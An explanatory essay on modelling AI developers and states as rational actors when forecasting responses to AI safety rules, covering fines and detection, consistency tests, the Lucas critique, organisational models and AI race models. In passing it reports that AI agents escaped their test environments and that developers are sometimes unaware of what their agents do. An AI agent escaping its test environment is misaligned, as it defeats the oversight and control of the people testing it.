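# Modelling AI developers and states as rational actors when forecasting their responses to safety rules

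## What is being forecast and what "rational" means

A rational-actor model predicts what a person, company or state will do by assuming that it has goals and chooses the action that best serves those goals. Economists and political scientists use such models to work out how people respond to taxes, fines and threats. In AI policy, the actors are developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train general-purpose AI models, and governments, which regulate the developers and compete with one another over AI hardware.

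Anyone who writes a safety rule has to guess how AI developers and states will respond, which requires assumptions about how they behave. The rule writer could assume that a developer has clear aims, holds sound beliefs and calculates correctly, or make the weaker assumption that it will keep behaving roughly as it has so far. Much of the disagreement over these models is about whether the weaker assumption is enough, and where it fails.

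### Who makes the forecasts, and about what

Regulators routinely make forecasts, though often under another name. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, advises governments assessing a proposed rule to set out an enforcement regime and a strategy for ensuring compliance, which requires a view on who would otherwise break the rule. In the United States, the White House budget office's guidance is that agencies should describe the world without the new rule, taking into account how far firms comply with other rules. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, graded 72 rules on that description. It was unclear or missing in four, and in 15 more the agency seemed to have asserted it without analysis or evidence. Work on AI rules is even more limited. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, found few attempts to quantify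 what proposed regulation would do.

A developer facing a safety rule can comply with it, violate it, lobby to change it, move the work to another country, or withdraw a product from the market. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) adds less visible responses, such as reducing formal exposure without changing the underlying practice, or shifting risk onto downstream users. Companies themselves raise the prospect of relocating. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's submission to a British consultation on copyright, which described companies as "making strategic decisions on where to train models". This is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do, because a company benefits when a government believes it might leave, even if it would stay.

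Regulators also need a separate forecast for each firm. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new model, while "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A forecast that treated all developers as one representative actor would have missed this difference.

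The rules that matter here include safety duties, which require a developer to find and reduce dangers in its models, and disclosure demands, which require it to reveal information about its models or safety practices. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks that include chemical and biological threats, cyber offences and loss of human control, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal disclosure demands under the Act in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

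Compute controls restrict who may buy, sell or use advanced AI chips. A government that imposes them wants to know whether a rival will buy through middlemen, rent computing power abroad, build its own chips or retaliate. A US rule of November 2026 addresses renting by requiring a licence for chips going to data centres in any country that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries. The commerce secretary's judgement that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is also a forecast.

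### The terms

An actor's preferences are its ranking of possible outcomes. A payoff is a number that represents how much the actor values an outcome. It need not measure money, since a developer may also value being first or avoiding press coverage. The expected payoff of an option is the sum of the payoffs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing 600 million euros, with no loss otherwise, has an expected payoff of minus 60 million euros.

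An equilibrium (short for Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one per actor, such that no actor would gain by changing only its own. It can be bad for every actor. Suppose two developers both skimp on testing because either one would lose its customers to the other if it alone tested properly. Neither would gain by changing course alone, so this is an equilibrium, even if they would both prefer that both test properly.

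A unitary actor model treats a company or a state as one decision maker. This is a simplification, since a developer contains lawyers, safety researchers, salespeople and a board with different goals and knowledge. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, concludes that regulation is most likely to work when its design fits how people do and coordinate responsible AI work within and across organisations. A company may even lack a clear view of its own conduct. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said that developers are sometimes unaware of what their own AI agents are doing, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), from the Portuguese outlet ECO. A forecaster who assumes a single, well-informed decision maker should expect some errors from that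 assumption alone.

An actor's choices are consistent if some fixed ranking of options could account for them all. For example, no fixed ranking fits a developer that chooses complying with a rule over withdrawing its product, withdrawing over evading the rule, and evading over complying. A developer that gives up any amount of profit to release first is still consistent, because consistency does not require good sense.

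A behavioural disposition is a stable tendency to respond to a kind of situation in a certain way. It might come from calculation, habit, a cautious legal department or a founder's temperament, and the forecaster does not have to know which.

### Three strengths of assumption

The most demanding assumption is full rationality with equilibrium. Each actor has stable, consistent preferences, holds beliefs supported by its evidence, picks the option with the highest expected payoff and expects the others to do the same. The forecaster writes down everyone's options and payoffs and solves for the equilibrium. This method can produce a prediction for a rule that no actor has ever faced. However, the forecaster must usually guess the payoffs, and a game can have several equilibria with no mathematical basis for choosing between them.

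Assuming only consistency is much less demanding. The forecaster drops the assumptions about sound beliefs and about what each actor expects of the others, but still assumes a fixed ranking and infers as much of it as past choices reveal. If the developer above chose complying over withdrawing, and withdrawing over evading, the forecaster can predict that it would choose complying over evading without estimating any payoffs. If past choices leave two options unranked, the method can't predict which one the actor will choose.

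A forecaster who assumes a stable disposition also drops the ranking and infers a tendency from past conduct. The US chip rule partly uses this approach. Officials who review licences for the five added countries will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it has coordinated on enforcement, according to National Law Review. It is hard to decide which past cases are comparable. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Ten months later the same agency restricted remote access. A forecaster could conclude that Washington tends to loosen its rules or to tighten them, depending on which of these decisions they count.

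These assumptions sometimes lead to the same forecast. A fully rational firm in unchanging circumstances will keep making the same choice, so its next choice can be predicted from its record. An accurate forecast from the record is therefore no evidence that the firm is irrational, and a rational-actor model can forecast accurately even if the firm isn't rational.

Applied work tends to mix the methods. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, catalogued ways in which firms might respond to the AI Act with "avoision", conduct that keeps to the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They included a manoeuvre only if it was economically rational, for instance because it cut compliance costs. Because there was little evidence of such conduct under the new Act, they supported many of their predictions with past episodes from other industries. For example, Chrysler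 designed a 2001 vehicle to qualify as a "light truck", a class with easier environmental rules. Light trucks also faced an import tax, so the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats. Such episodes show that some firms engage in avoision but not how often, because a search for past dodges misses every firm that had a profitable dodge available and didn't use it. The catalogue is therefore better read as a list of possible responses than as a set of forecasts.

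### A fine set against a cost

A made-up case shows how the methods come apart. The penalty comes from the AI Act, where the European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer has a turnover of 20 billion euros, so the largest possible fine is 600 million. Complying with the rule costs 80 million. If the developer cares only about expected money, it complies when

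probability of detection × fine > cost of compliance.

With a detection probability of 0.1, the expected fine is 60 million, less than the 80 million cost of complying, so the calculating firm violates. At 0.2, the expected fine is 120 million and the firm complies. It switches at a probability of 80/600, or about 0.13.

A second forecaster ignores all this and looks at the firm's record. The firm complied with four of five earlier rules, so this forecaster gives compliance a probability of 0.8 in both cases.

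The two forecasters rarely disagree while rules stay much the same. If the five earlier rules all came with a detection probability near 0.2, both expect the firm to comply with a similar sixth rule. If the regulator then loses half its inspectors and detection falls to 0.1, the forecast based on calculation changes to violation. The forecast based on the firm's record is still compliance, because the firm built that record under the old conditions. The record will be misleading if the firm used to comply because it was profitable, and the calculation will be misleading if the firm complied because its lawyers always insist on it. Since the methods disagree when rules change, those cases are the informative tests.

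A forecaster who assumes only that the firm is consistent can predict its response in some cases but not others. Suppose the firm once complied with a rule that had the same cost and fine but a detection probability of 0.15. If the probability is now 0.2, violation is less attractive than it was then, so the firm should comply again. If it is now 0.1, violation is more attractive, and consistency alone doesn't determine whether the firm will comply.

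Full rationality with equilibrium adds the regulator's choices to the simple calculation. If the firm always complied, a regulator that pays for its inspections would stop inspecting, and the firm would then violate. Unless the regulator can commit in advance, the equilibrium probability of detection is about 0.13, which leaves the firm indifferent between complying and violating, and it violates some of the time. The prediction is therefore a rate of violation. That rate depends only on the regulator's payoffs, because it is the rate that makes the regulator indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. The firm's fine and cost determine only the probability of detection.

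This calculation is less solid than it looks because it depends on uncertain payoffs, and a forecaster who may pick them after the event can "explain" any decision. The 600 million fine is a maximum, and the Commission must take account of the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. If the fine were halved, the firm would violate even at a detection probability of 0.2. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. If detection also cost the firm 300 million in lost sales, the expected loss at a detection probability of 0.1 would be 90 million and the firm would comply. The cost of compliance is also uncertain. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to 400,000 euros to bring some systems into line with the Act, and of up to 17 percent on top of development costs, which is 170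 million for a developer that spends a billion euros on a model. With a fine of 600 million, the detection probability above which compliance is worthwhile is less than one in a thousand for the smaller figure and about 0.28 for the larger.

Five cases are weak evidence, since a firm that decided by tossing a coin would comply with at least four of five rules about 19 percent of the time. The more serious problem is that the record contains only the violations that somebody noticed. If each violation had a 0.1 probability of being detected, a firm that broke all five rules would still have a clean record 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). This problem applies to AI, where ECO reported that the Commission learned from the press about some cases in which AI agents had escaped their test environments.

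### How to score a forecast

The simplest measure of accuracy is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that turned out right. It doesn't reflect how confident the forecasts were, so forecasters often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

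Suppose the developer now faces five new rules and complies with four. The forecaster who relied on the record gave compliance a probability of 0.8 each time. The four correct forecasts each score 0.04 and the wrong one scores 0.64, for an average of 0.16. A forecaster who was certain of compliance every time scores 0.20. Both have a hit rate of 80 percent, but the second has a worse Brier score because a wrong forecast made with certainty receives a larger penalty.

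Whether 0.16 is a good score depends on the baseline, a simple forecast that a model must beat to show that it adds anything. The usual baselines are "no change" and the past rate of compliance. Where most firms obey most rules, always predicting compliance will usually be right, even without a theory of why firms comply. Here the baseline is the firm's past rate of compliance, so the model of the calculating firm has to score below 0.16. If it gave a 0.9 probability of compliance for each of the four rules that the firm obeyed and 0.4 for the one it broke, it would score 0.04. Giving 0.3 instead of 0.9 for just one of the obeyed rules would raise its score to 0.136 and erase most of the improvement.

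The test also has to be out of sample, on cases the forecaster did not use to build or fit the model. Otherwise the forecaster can choose payoffs to match outcomes that are already known. Someone also has to define compliance beforehand. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a firm adopts the paperwork and review bodies that satisfy a regulator but leaves its practices largely unchanged. A prediction that such a firm will comply would be right if compliance means having the documents but wrong if it means reducing the risk.

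## How much consistency a forecast needs in theory

Economists have argued since at least the 1950s about whether a forecast of people's behaviour needs true assumptions about how they decide. Several well-known results suggest that these assumptions need very little accuracy, while others, mostly about policy changes and games between a few players, suggest that they need a lot.

### Judging a model by its predictions

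In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) argued that nobody can test a theory by checking how realistic its assumptions are, because no theory is fully realistic. A complete description of the wheat market, for example, would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes. He considered a theory realistic enough if it predicts well enough for the purpose, or better than its rivals. His best-known illustration is the expert billiard player, who plays as if he knew the mathematics of angles and collisions, though he may never have studied it. The same as-if reasoning applies to a firm, which may set prices by habit and still behave as if it had calculated the most profitable price.

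As-if reasoning needs an explanation of why habits would resemble calculation, and Friedman's explanation was selection. Firms whose habits happen to be profitable grow, while the rest lose money and survive only with outside funding. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had already proposed a similar account that relied on neither profit maximisation nor foresight.

Market selection only weakly guarantees that AI developers maximise profit. Investors can keep a loss-making developer alive for years, which is the exception Friedman himself allowed. Selection is also less reliable when there are few firms. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that where firms have market power, those that maximise profit are not necessarily the best survivors. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chances of survival, but it may lower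 its rivals' chances even more. Suppose two developers each earn 100 million euros, and one cuts its prices so far that it loses 10 million and its rival loses 30 million, leaving them with 90 million and 70 million. If the richer firm is more likely to survive, selection has favoured the one that gave up profit. If the same 30 million loss were spread across a hundred rivals, each would lose only 0.3 million, and the price cutter would fall behind.

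Friedman's own example of cigarette makers shows how much judgement his test leaves to the forecaster. He expected that treating them as perfect competitors, firms too small to affect the market price, would give broadly correct results for a cigarette tax. The same assumption failed for price controls in the Second World War. Perfect competitors facing higher costs and a fixed price would have cut production, but production rose substantially because, he thought, each firm wanted to protect its market share and brand. He wrote that this failure "would doubtless have been recognised before the event", but he made that claim only afterwards. Like the wartime cigarette makers, AI developers are few and compete for market share, so a model that predicts their response to one kind of rule well could easily fail on another.

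Friedman's criterion is still the right one for choosing between models that have a record of predictions. It helps little with a new kind of rule, because no model has a record there yet.

### Three choices and a consistency check

A forecaster who doesn't want to assume profit maximisation can ask whether a firm's past choices fit any ranking at all. Sydney Afriat (1967) answered this question in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* for a buyer whose prices and purchases are known. He showed that, if the buyer always values having more, stable preferences can account for all the purchases if and only if the purchases never form a contradictory cycle.

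In a made-up example, a developer has 10 million euros a year for safety work and buys one of three programmes: an outside audit, a red team (people who attack a model to find its faults) or a security upgrade.

| Year | Audit | Red team | Security upgrade | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 12 | Audit |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9 | Red team |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 10 | Security upgrade |

In year 1 the developer bought the audit although the red team was cheaper, so it ranks the audit above the red team. The upgrade was beyond its budget, so we can't tell from this choice how it ranks the upgrade. Its choice in year 2 implies that it ranks the red team above the upgrade, and its choice in year 3 implies that it ranks the upgrade above the audit. Any two of these choices are consistent with each other, but all three together form a cycle, so no fixed ranking fits them.

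Now suppose that the audit had cost 11 million in year 3. The developer couldn't have afforded it, the cycle disappears, and the ranking is audit, red team, upgrade. Afriat's theorem also supplies payoffs. Write *xᵢ* for what the developer bought in year *i*, *pᵢ* for that year's prices, *Uᵢ* for the payoff from the purchase and *λᵢ* for the value of an extra million that year. The choices are consistent exactly when there are numbers *Uᵢ* and positive numbers *λᵢ* such that, for every pair of years,

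*Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ (pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ)*.

The term in brackets is how much more the year *j* purchase would have cost in year *i*. Payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 for the audit, red team and upgrade, with *λ* equal to 1, 1 and 2, satisfy all six inequalities. With the original prices, the audit's payoff would have to be higher than the red team's, the red team's higher than the upgrade's, and the upgrade's higher than the audit's, which is impossible.

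If all three programmes cost 10 million next year and the developer must choose one, the forecaster can now predict an audit, even though the developer never had to choose directly between the audit and the upgrade. But many other payoffs would fit the developer's past choices equally well, so the forecaster knows how the developer ranks the programmes but very little about how strongly it prefers one to another.

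Passing the check is also weak evidence of consistency. In each year of the original table the developer could afford exactly two programmes, so there are eight possible patterns of choice, and only two are cycles. A developer that chose by coin toss each year would pass three times out of four. Longer records make the test harder, but outsiders rarely see a developer's real options or what each would have cost. Failing is also ambiguous, because a firm that changed its chief executive between years 2 and 3 may simply have changed its preferences.

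### Order from random choosers

Even consistency may be unnecessary if the forecast concerns a large group. Becker (1962), in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, used buyers' budgets instead of their preferences to explain why demand for a good falls when its price rises. Buyers with a fixed budget cannot afford as much of the good at the higher price, so even buyers who choose at random will on average buy less of it.

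Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a short proof for two goods that average demand falls as price rises even when buyers choose at random. A buyer with income *I* spends a random share *α* on a good with price *p*, so the quantity bought is *αI/p*. If the average share is *ᾱ*, average demand is *ᾱI/p*, which falls when *p* rises, whatever the distribution of *α* (as long as its average stays the same and isn't zero). Peck also notes that a person with ordinary, stable preferences would have exactly this demand. A forecaster who treats a crowd of random buyers as one rational buyer will therefore predict average demand correctly, even though the buyers aren't choosing rationally.

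Suppose 1,000 firms each divide 60,000 euros at random between AI chips and other equipment, with every division equally likely. At 20,000 euros a chip, they buy an average of 1.5 chips each (counting fractions of a chip), or about 1,500 in total. A tax that raises the price to 30,000 euros cuts the total to about 1,000. A forecaster can predict these totals very reliably without being able to predict what any one firm will do.

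This reliability falls when there are only a few buyers. If each firm draws a new random share after the tax, any single firm has a one-in-three chance of buying more chips than before. The chance that total purchases rise is about 14 percent for five firms and practically zero for 1,000. The firms must also choose independently for their errors to cancel out. Leading developers watch each other closely, and if they all tend to change their purchases in the same direction, five of them are hardly more predictable than one.

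Large developers break two other conditions of the argument. They can often raise more money when costs rise, so their budgets aren't fixed, and they may be big enough to negotiate prices. Langlois (2009) recounts in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* that the economist Israel Kirzner objected at the time that Becker hadn't really eliminated rationality, partly because the consumers in Becker's argument still take prices as given.

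*Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) goes further than Becker and concludes that if budgets and the threat of bankruptcy produce the orderly response, a forecaster should study those institutions and can largely ignore how individuals decide. Different institutions would then produce different regularities. This is encouraging for forecasting responses to AI rules that physically limit what developers can do. If a government can stop chips from reaching a data centre, it can forecast that the data centre won't run those chips without knowing much about the owner's preferences, though it needs to know them to forecast what the owner will do instead.

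In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) simulated a double auction, in which buyers and sellers post prices and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. The traders were programs that posted random prices, except that no buyer could pay more than the good was worth to it and no seller could accept less than its cost.

Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtain. Suppose two buyers value a good at 10 and 6, and two sellers can make it for 4 and 8. The best result is a single trade between the first buyer and the first seller, which creates a gain of 6. If the first buyer trades with the second seller and the second buyer with the first seller, each trade gains 2, so efficiency is 67 percent. The random traders came close to 100 percent, which Gode and Sunder attributed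 to the auction's structure. Almost thirty years later, in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, Sunder (2022) still attributed efficiency to the rules of markets and social institutions.

These simulated markets had only 12 traders, according to a review by Ladley, so they did not need a crowd to be efficient. But Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute that the auction made them efficient. An auctioneer can stop buyers from bidding money they don't have, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to them, because the auctioneer doesn't know that value. The limit on bids is therefore an assumption that traders refuse to lose money, which is a small part of rationality. Without that limit, the simulated markets were not efficient.

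Gjerstad and Shachat also found that prices in these markets never settled down. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with human traders, and 1.74 with programs that learned from earlier bids which offers were likely to succeed and then chose the best one. So assuming that traders refuse to take losses was enough to predict who ends up with the goods. Predicting prices also required assuming some learning, but far less than full rationality. The efficiency result may be fragile in another way, because *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated it and found that it depended on an unnoticed assumption about the market's procedures.

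The random-trader results are most useful for forecasting markets that rules create or restrict, such as the market for chips. They are least useful for forecasting what a particular company will do, because a developer deciding whether to report a dangerous model is not in an auction, and no procedure sorts good responses from bad ones.

### When a new rule changes the pattern

All the arguments so far assume that whatever produced past behaviour stays in place. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*, argued that a change of policy may itself disturb it. Economists at the time fitted equations to past data and used them to compare policies. Lucas pointed out that the numbers in those equations reflected decisions people had made while expecting the old policy to continue. One of his examples was a tax credit for investment. How much equipment a firm buys this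 year depends on how long it expects the credit to last, so data from a period of short-lived credits are a poor guide to the effect of a permanent one.

A forecaster estimates a response *θ* from past data and treats it as a constant. Lucas replaced it with *θ(λ)*, where *λ* is the policy in force (unrelated to Afriat's *λ*). The forecaster can estimate *θ* under the old policy from the data, but needs its value under the new one.

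Suppose developers have reported 90 percent of their safety incidents under a voluntary scheme without penalties, and the regulator now decides to use the reports as grounds for fines. Reporting an incident leads to an expected fine of 5 million euros, while hiding it carries a one-in-ten chance of a 30 million euro fine. Hiding costs 3 million on average, so a developer that cares only about money stops reporting. If the fine for hiding were 60 million, the expected cost would be 6 million and the developer would report. A forecast based only on past conduct would be 90 percent in both cases, so the regulator couldn't use it to work out which fine is high enough.

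A developer's record may still predict its behaviour under a new rule if its engineers report incidents out of professional habit, as with the firm whose lawyers always insist on complying. Lucas's critique therefore applies most strongly to actors that notice a rule and recalculate, and does not apply to purely habitual ones. This makes fully rational developers harder to forecast from their records than habitual ones.

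Lucas's argument doesn't settle how much this matters in practice. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Neil Ericsson and John Irons (1995) searched the literature that cited him and found almost no solid evidence that the effect had disrupted actual economic equations. This gives some support to forecasting from records, but those equations mostly described whole economies, where many people barely notice a policy change. A large AI developer employs lawyers to read every rule that affects it, so it should adjust faster than the average household.

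A rational-actor model improves on extrapolating from past behaviour only if the model's payoffs are more stable than that behaviour. A forecaster who infers how much a developer cares about its reputation from a time when the public ignored AI could be just as wrong after a major accident as one who extrapolated from what the developer did before.

### What the players must know about each other

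Assuming that actors are rational does not by itself justify forecasting an equilibrium. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to publish their safety tests. If both publish, each gets a payoff of 3. A developer that withholds gets 2 whatever the other does, and one that publishes alone gets 0. Both publishing and both withholding are equilibria.

Suppose the first developer expects the second to withhold, while the second expects the first to publish. The first then withholds and the second publishes. Each has made the best choice given its beliefs, but those beliefs don't match. The result isn't an equilibrium, because the second developer would have done better to withhold.

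Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, showed what knowledge would rule this out. If every player is rational and knows what the others will do, their choices form an equilibrium. Usually players can only assign probabilities to the others' choices, which Aumann and Brandenburger call conjectures. With two players, the conjectures form an equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows the other's conjecture and knows that the other is rational. The equilibrium probability of detection in the previous section's inspection example, about 0.13, can therefore be what the developer believes, and the regulator needn't choose its targets by lottery.

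With three or more players, the conditions are much more demanding. The players must have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have seen different information. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Aumann and Brandenburger gave examples in which the result fails when one of the conditions is missing. The players' rationality doesn't have to be common knowledge.

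A new safety rule that involves several developers, a regulator and a rival government is very unlikely to meet these conditions. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so players may still reach an equilibrium in other ways, for example by facing the same situation repeatedly and dropping whatever works badly. An equilibrium forecast is therefore more believable for the tenth annual round of disclosures than for the first. It also needs fewer assumptions if each player has an option that is best regardless of what the others do, because their beliefs about each other then don't matter.

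### Companies and states as single actors

The players in these models are single decision makers. To examine how well that describes a government, Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) explains the 1962 crisis with three models. In the rational actor model, a unified government picks the action that best serves its goals. In the organisational process model, the government's action is the output of departments that follow standard procedures. In the governmental politics model, the action results from bargaining among officials with different interests and amounts of power.

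The Soviet missile sites in Cuba are hard to explain with the rational actor model, because the Soviet Union wanted secrecy but left the sites without camouflage and easy to recognise from the air. Allison's organisational explanation was that the crews built them as they always had at home, where they did not need to hide them. He used the politics model to explain the American blockade as the outcome of a struggle among the president's advisers, some of whom wanted an air strike.

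To predict how a developer will respond to a disclosure demand, a forecaster using the rational actor model would compare what the developer would lose by disclosing with the penalty for refusing. One using the organisational model would look at which documents the company already produces and expect it to send those. One using the politics model would ask whether the general counsel or the head of safety has more influence. The last two models require inside information that regulators often lack. Allison was also explaining a crisis whose outcome he knew, so his success is no evidence that the richer models predict better. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond argued in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) that his rational actor model was too simple for a fair comparison, in particular because it neglected how each government anticipated the other's moves.

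Internal disagreement can add noise or, worse, leave an organisation without consistent preferences even if every member has them. Suppose a developer decides by majority among three equally powerful factions, which rank the responses to a new rule as follows.

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Withdraw the product | Comply | Sue |
| Sales team | Comply | Sue | Withdraw the product |
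| Lawyers | Sue | Withdraw the product | Comply |

The safety team and the lawyers prefer withdrawing to complying. The safety and sales teams prefer complying to suing. The sales team and the lawyers prefer suing to withdrawing. Every option loses to another by two to one, so the company as a whole has no ranking that Afriat's method could recover. If the company votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the outcome, and a forecaster who knows every faction's preferences but not that order can't predict it.

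Such cycles are uncommon if the factions' rankings are unrelated to each other. Of the 216 ways three factions can rank three options, only 12, or about 6 percent, produce a cycle. Cycles can't occur if every faction places the options on the same line, such as from strict to lax, and prefers options closer to its own favourite. The middle faction's favourite then beats every other option. Disputes that mix money, principle and legal risk are harder to put on one line.

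In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit reply that organisations can be set up to avoid inconsistency. They focus more on judgements than preferences, but the difficulty is similar. Three directors, for example, might have to delay a model if it is both dangerous and covered by the rule. One believes both conditions are met, the second believes only that the model is dangerous, and the third believes only that the rule covers it. A majority thinks the model is dangerous and a majority thinks the rule covers it, but a majority also opposes a delay.

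List and Pettit propose that groups stop taking a separate majority vote on every question. The directors could vote only on whether the model is dangerous and whether the rule covers it, and let those two answers determine the decision. The company would then delay the model, in line with its stated reasons, even though two of its three directors oppose the delay. Letting one person make the final decision would also work. Whether a company fits the unitary actor assumption therefore depends on its procedures, which a forecaster can investigate. But a company with a good procedure on paper may not follow it under commercial pressure.

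For states, the dispute is partly about what "rational" means. In *How States Think* (2023), John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato claim that states are rational most of the time. They reject expected payoffs as the standard, arguing that leaders in international politics rarely know the probabilities. They consider a state rational if its policy rests on a credible theory of how the world works and comes from deliberation in which officials can argue freely. By this standard, they defend decisions that many historians regard as foolish, including Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, but they judge some others irrational, such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

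Keren Yarhi-Milo argues in *Why Smart Leaders Do Stupid Things* (2023) that the psychology of individual leaders matters more than Mearsheimer and Rosato allow. Brian Rathbun had already argued in *Reasoning of State* (2019) that leaders differ greatly in how carefully and objectively they think, and that Bismarck was unusually rational. If so, a new leader can change how a state makes decisions as well as what it wants.

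Mearsheimer and Rosato's position would be of little use for forecasting even if it were correct. A government might limit chip exports on the theory that this slows down its rival, or allow them on the theory that the rival will otherwise build its own industry. Both theories are credible, so a state could loosen or tighten its controls and count as rational either way. The forecaster has to find out which theory the officials hold. The full rationality assumed in equilibrium models yields much sharper predictions, but defending Mearsheimer and Rosato's looser definition doesn't support those predictions.

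### Direction, size and unprecedented rules

How much consistency a forecast needs depends on what the forecaster wants to know. The direction of a response is easiest to forecast, such as whether a higher fine will reduce violations. A consistent developer that already complies has no reason to stop when violation becomes more expensive and nothing else changes. Becker's argument requires even less consistency to establish the average direction, but it isn't reliable for a group as small as five firms. Lucas's critique matters less for forecasts of direction, as long as the forecaster knows which option the rule makes worse. The voting cycle is a bigger problem because a new agenda can reverse a company's decision even if nobody's preferences change.

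Equilibrium reasoning can overturn the obvious forecast that a higher fine will reduce violations. In the earlier inspection example, raising the maximum fine from 600 million to 1.2 billion euros lowers the detection probability at which the developer is indifferent between complying and violating from about 0.13 to 0.07. The regulator then inspects less, and the violation rate stays the same. But this result holds only if the regulator and developer understand each other about as well as Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions require. If the developer merely reads about the higher fine and becomes more cautious, the obvious forecast is better.

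The size of a response is harder to forecast. Afriat's method recovers the order of preferences and at best loose limits on their strength, so a regulator can't use it to predict whether a fine will prevent a tenth of violations or nine tenths. Constraints can determine the size of the response for a large group, as with the 1,000 chip buyers, but not for one developer. The forecaster has to estimate either a past response or a set of payoffs, and Lucas's critique applies most strongly to estimates of past responses when the new rule is very different from the old ones. Friedman's advice to use whichever model has had the smaller errors on similar rules, whatever its assumptions, is sound here. The early response may be smaller than a calculating firm's because organisational routines take time to change.

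For an unprecedented rule, such as a first requirement to obtain a licence before training a model, forecasters have no record of similar responses to extrapolate from. A consistent ranking of old options doesn't show where a new one would rank, unless the forecaster can describe it as a combination of things the developer has already chosen between. Only a model with explicit payoffs gives a definite answer, which is the best argument for assuming full rationality. But because no player has seen how the others respond to such a rule, their beliefs are least likely to match and the predicted equilibrium is least reliable. The forecaster can still rule out responses that the developer can't afford or physically carry out, and can consider which existing procedure its staff are likely to try first. That will often leave two or three plausible responses, and giving each a probability reflects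 the uncertainty better than naming a single equilibrium.

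## Equilibrium models of developers and states under safety rules

Since at least 2013, researchers have built equilibrium models of how AI developers and states would behave under pressure to move fast. Most describe a race in which each competitor can speed up by taking less care. Nearly all assume the competitors are fully rational, yet their forecasts range from unstoppable racing to voluntary restraint.

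### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

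A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The equilibrium is easiest to find if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it *ε/n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

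*se/µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses total safety. With *µ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.75, so the probability of disaster is 25 percent. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.3 and the probability of disaster rises to 70 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for better-informed teams. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risks, because the strong ones expect to win without them. If every team knows every capability, the leader cuts safety just enough to stop the runner-up from competing, so the danger is greatest when the two are close. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for *µ* = 1.5:

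| | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
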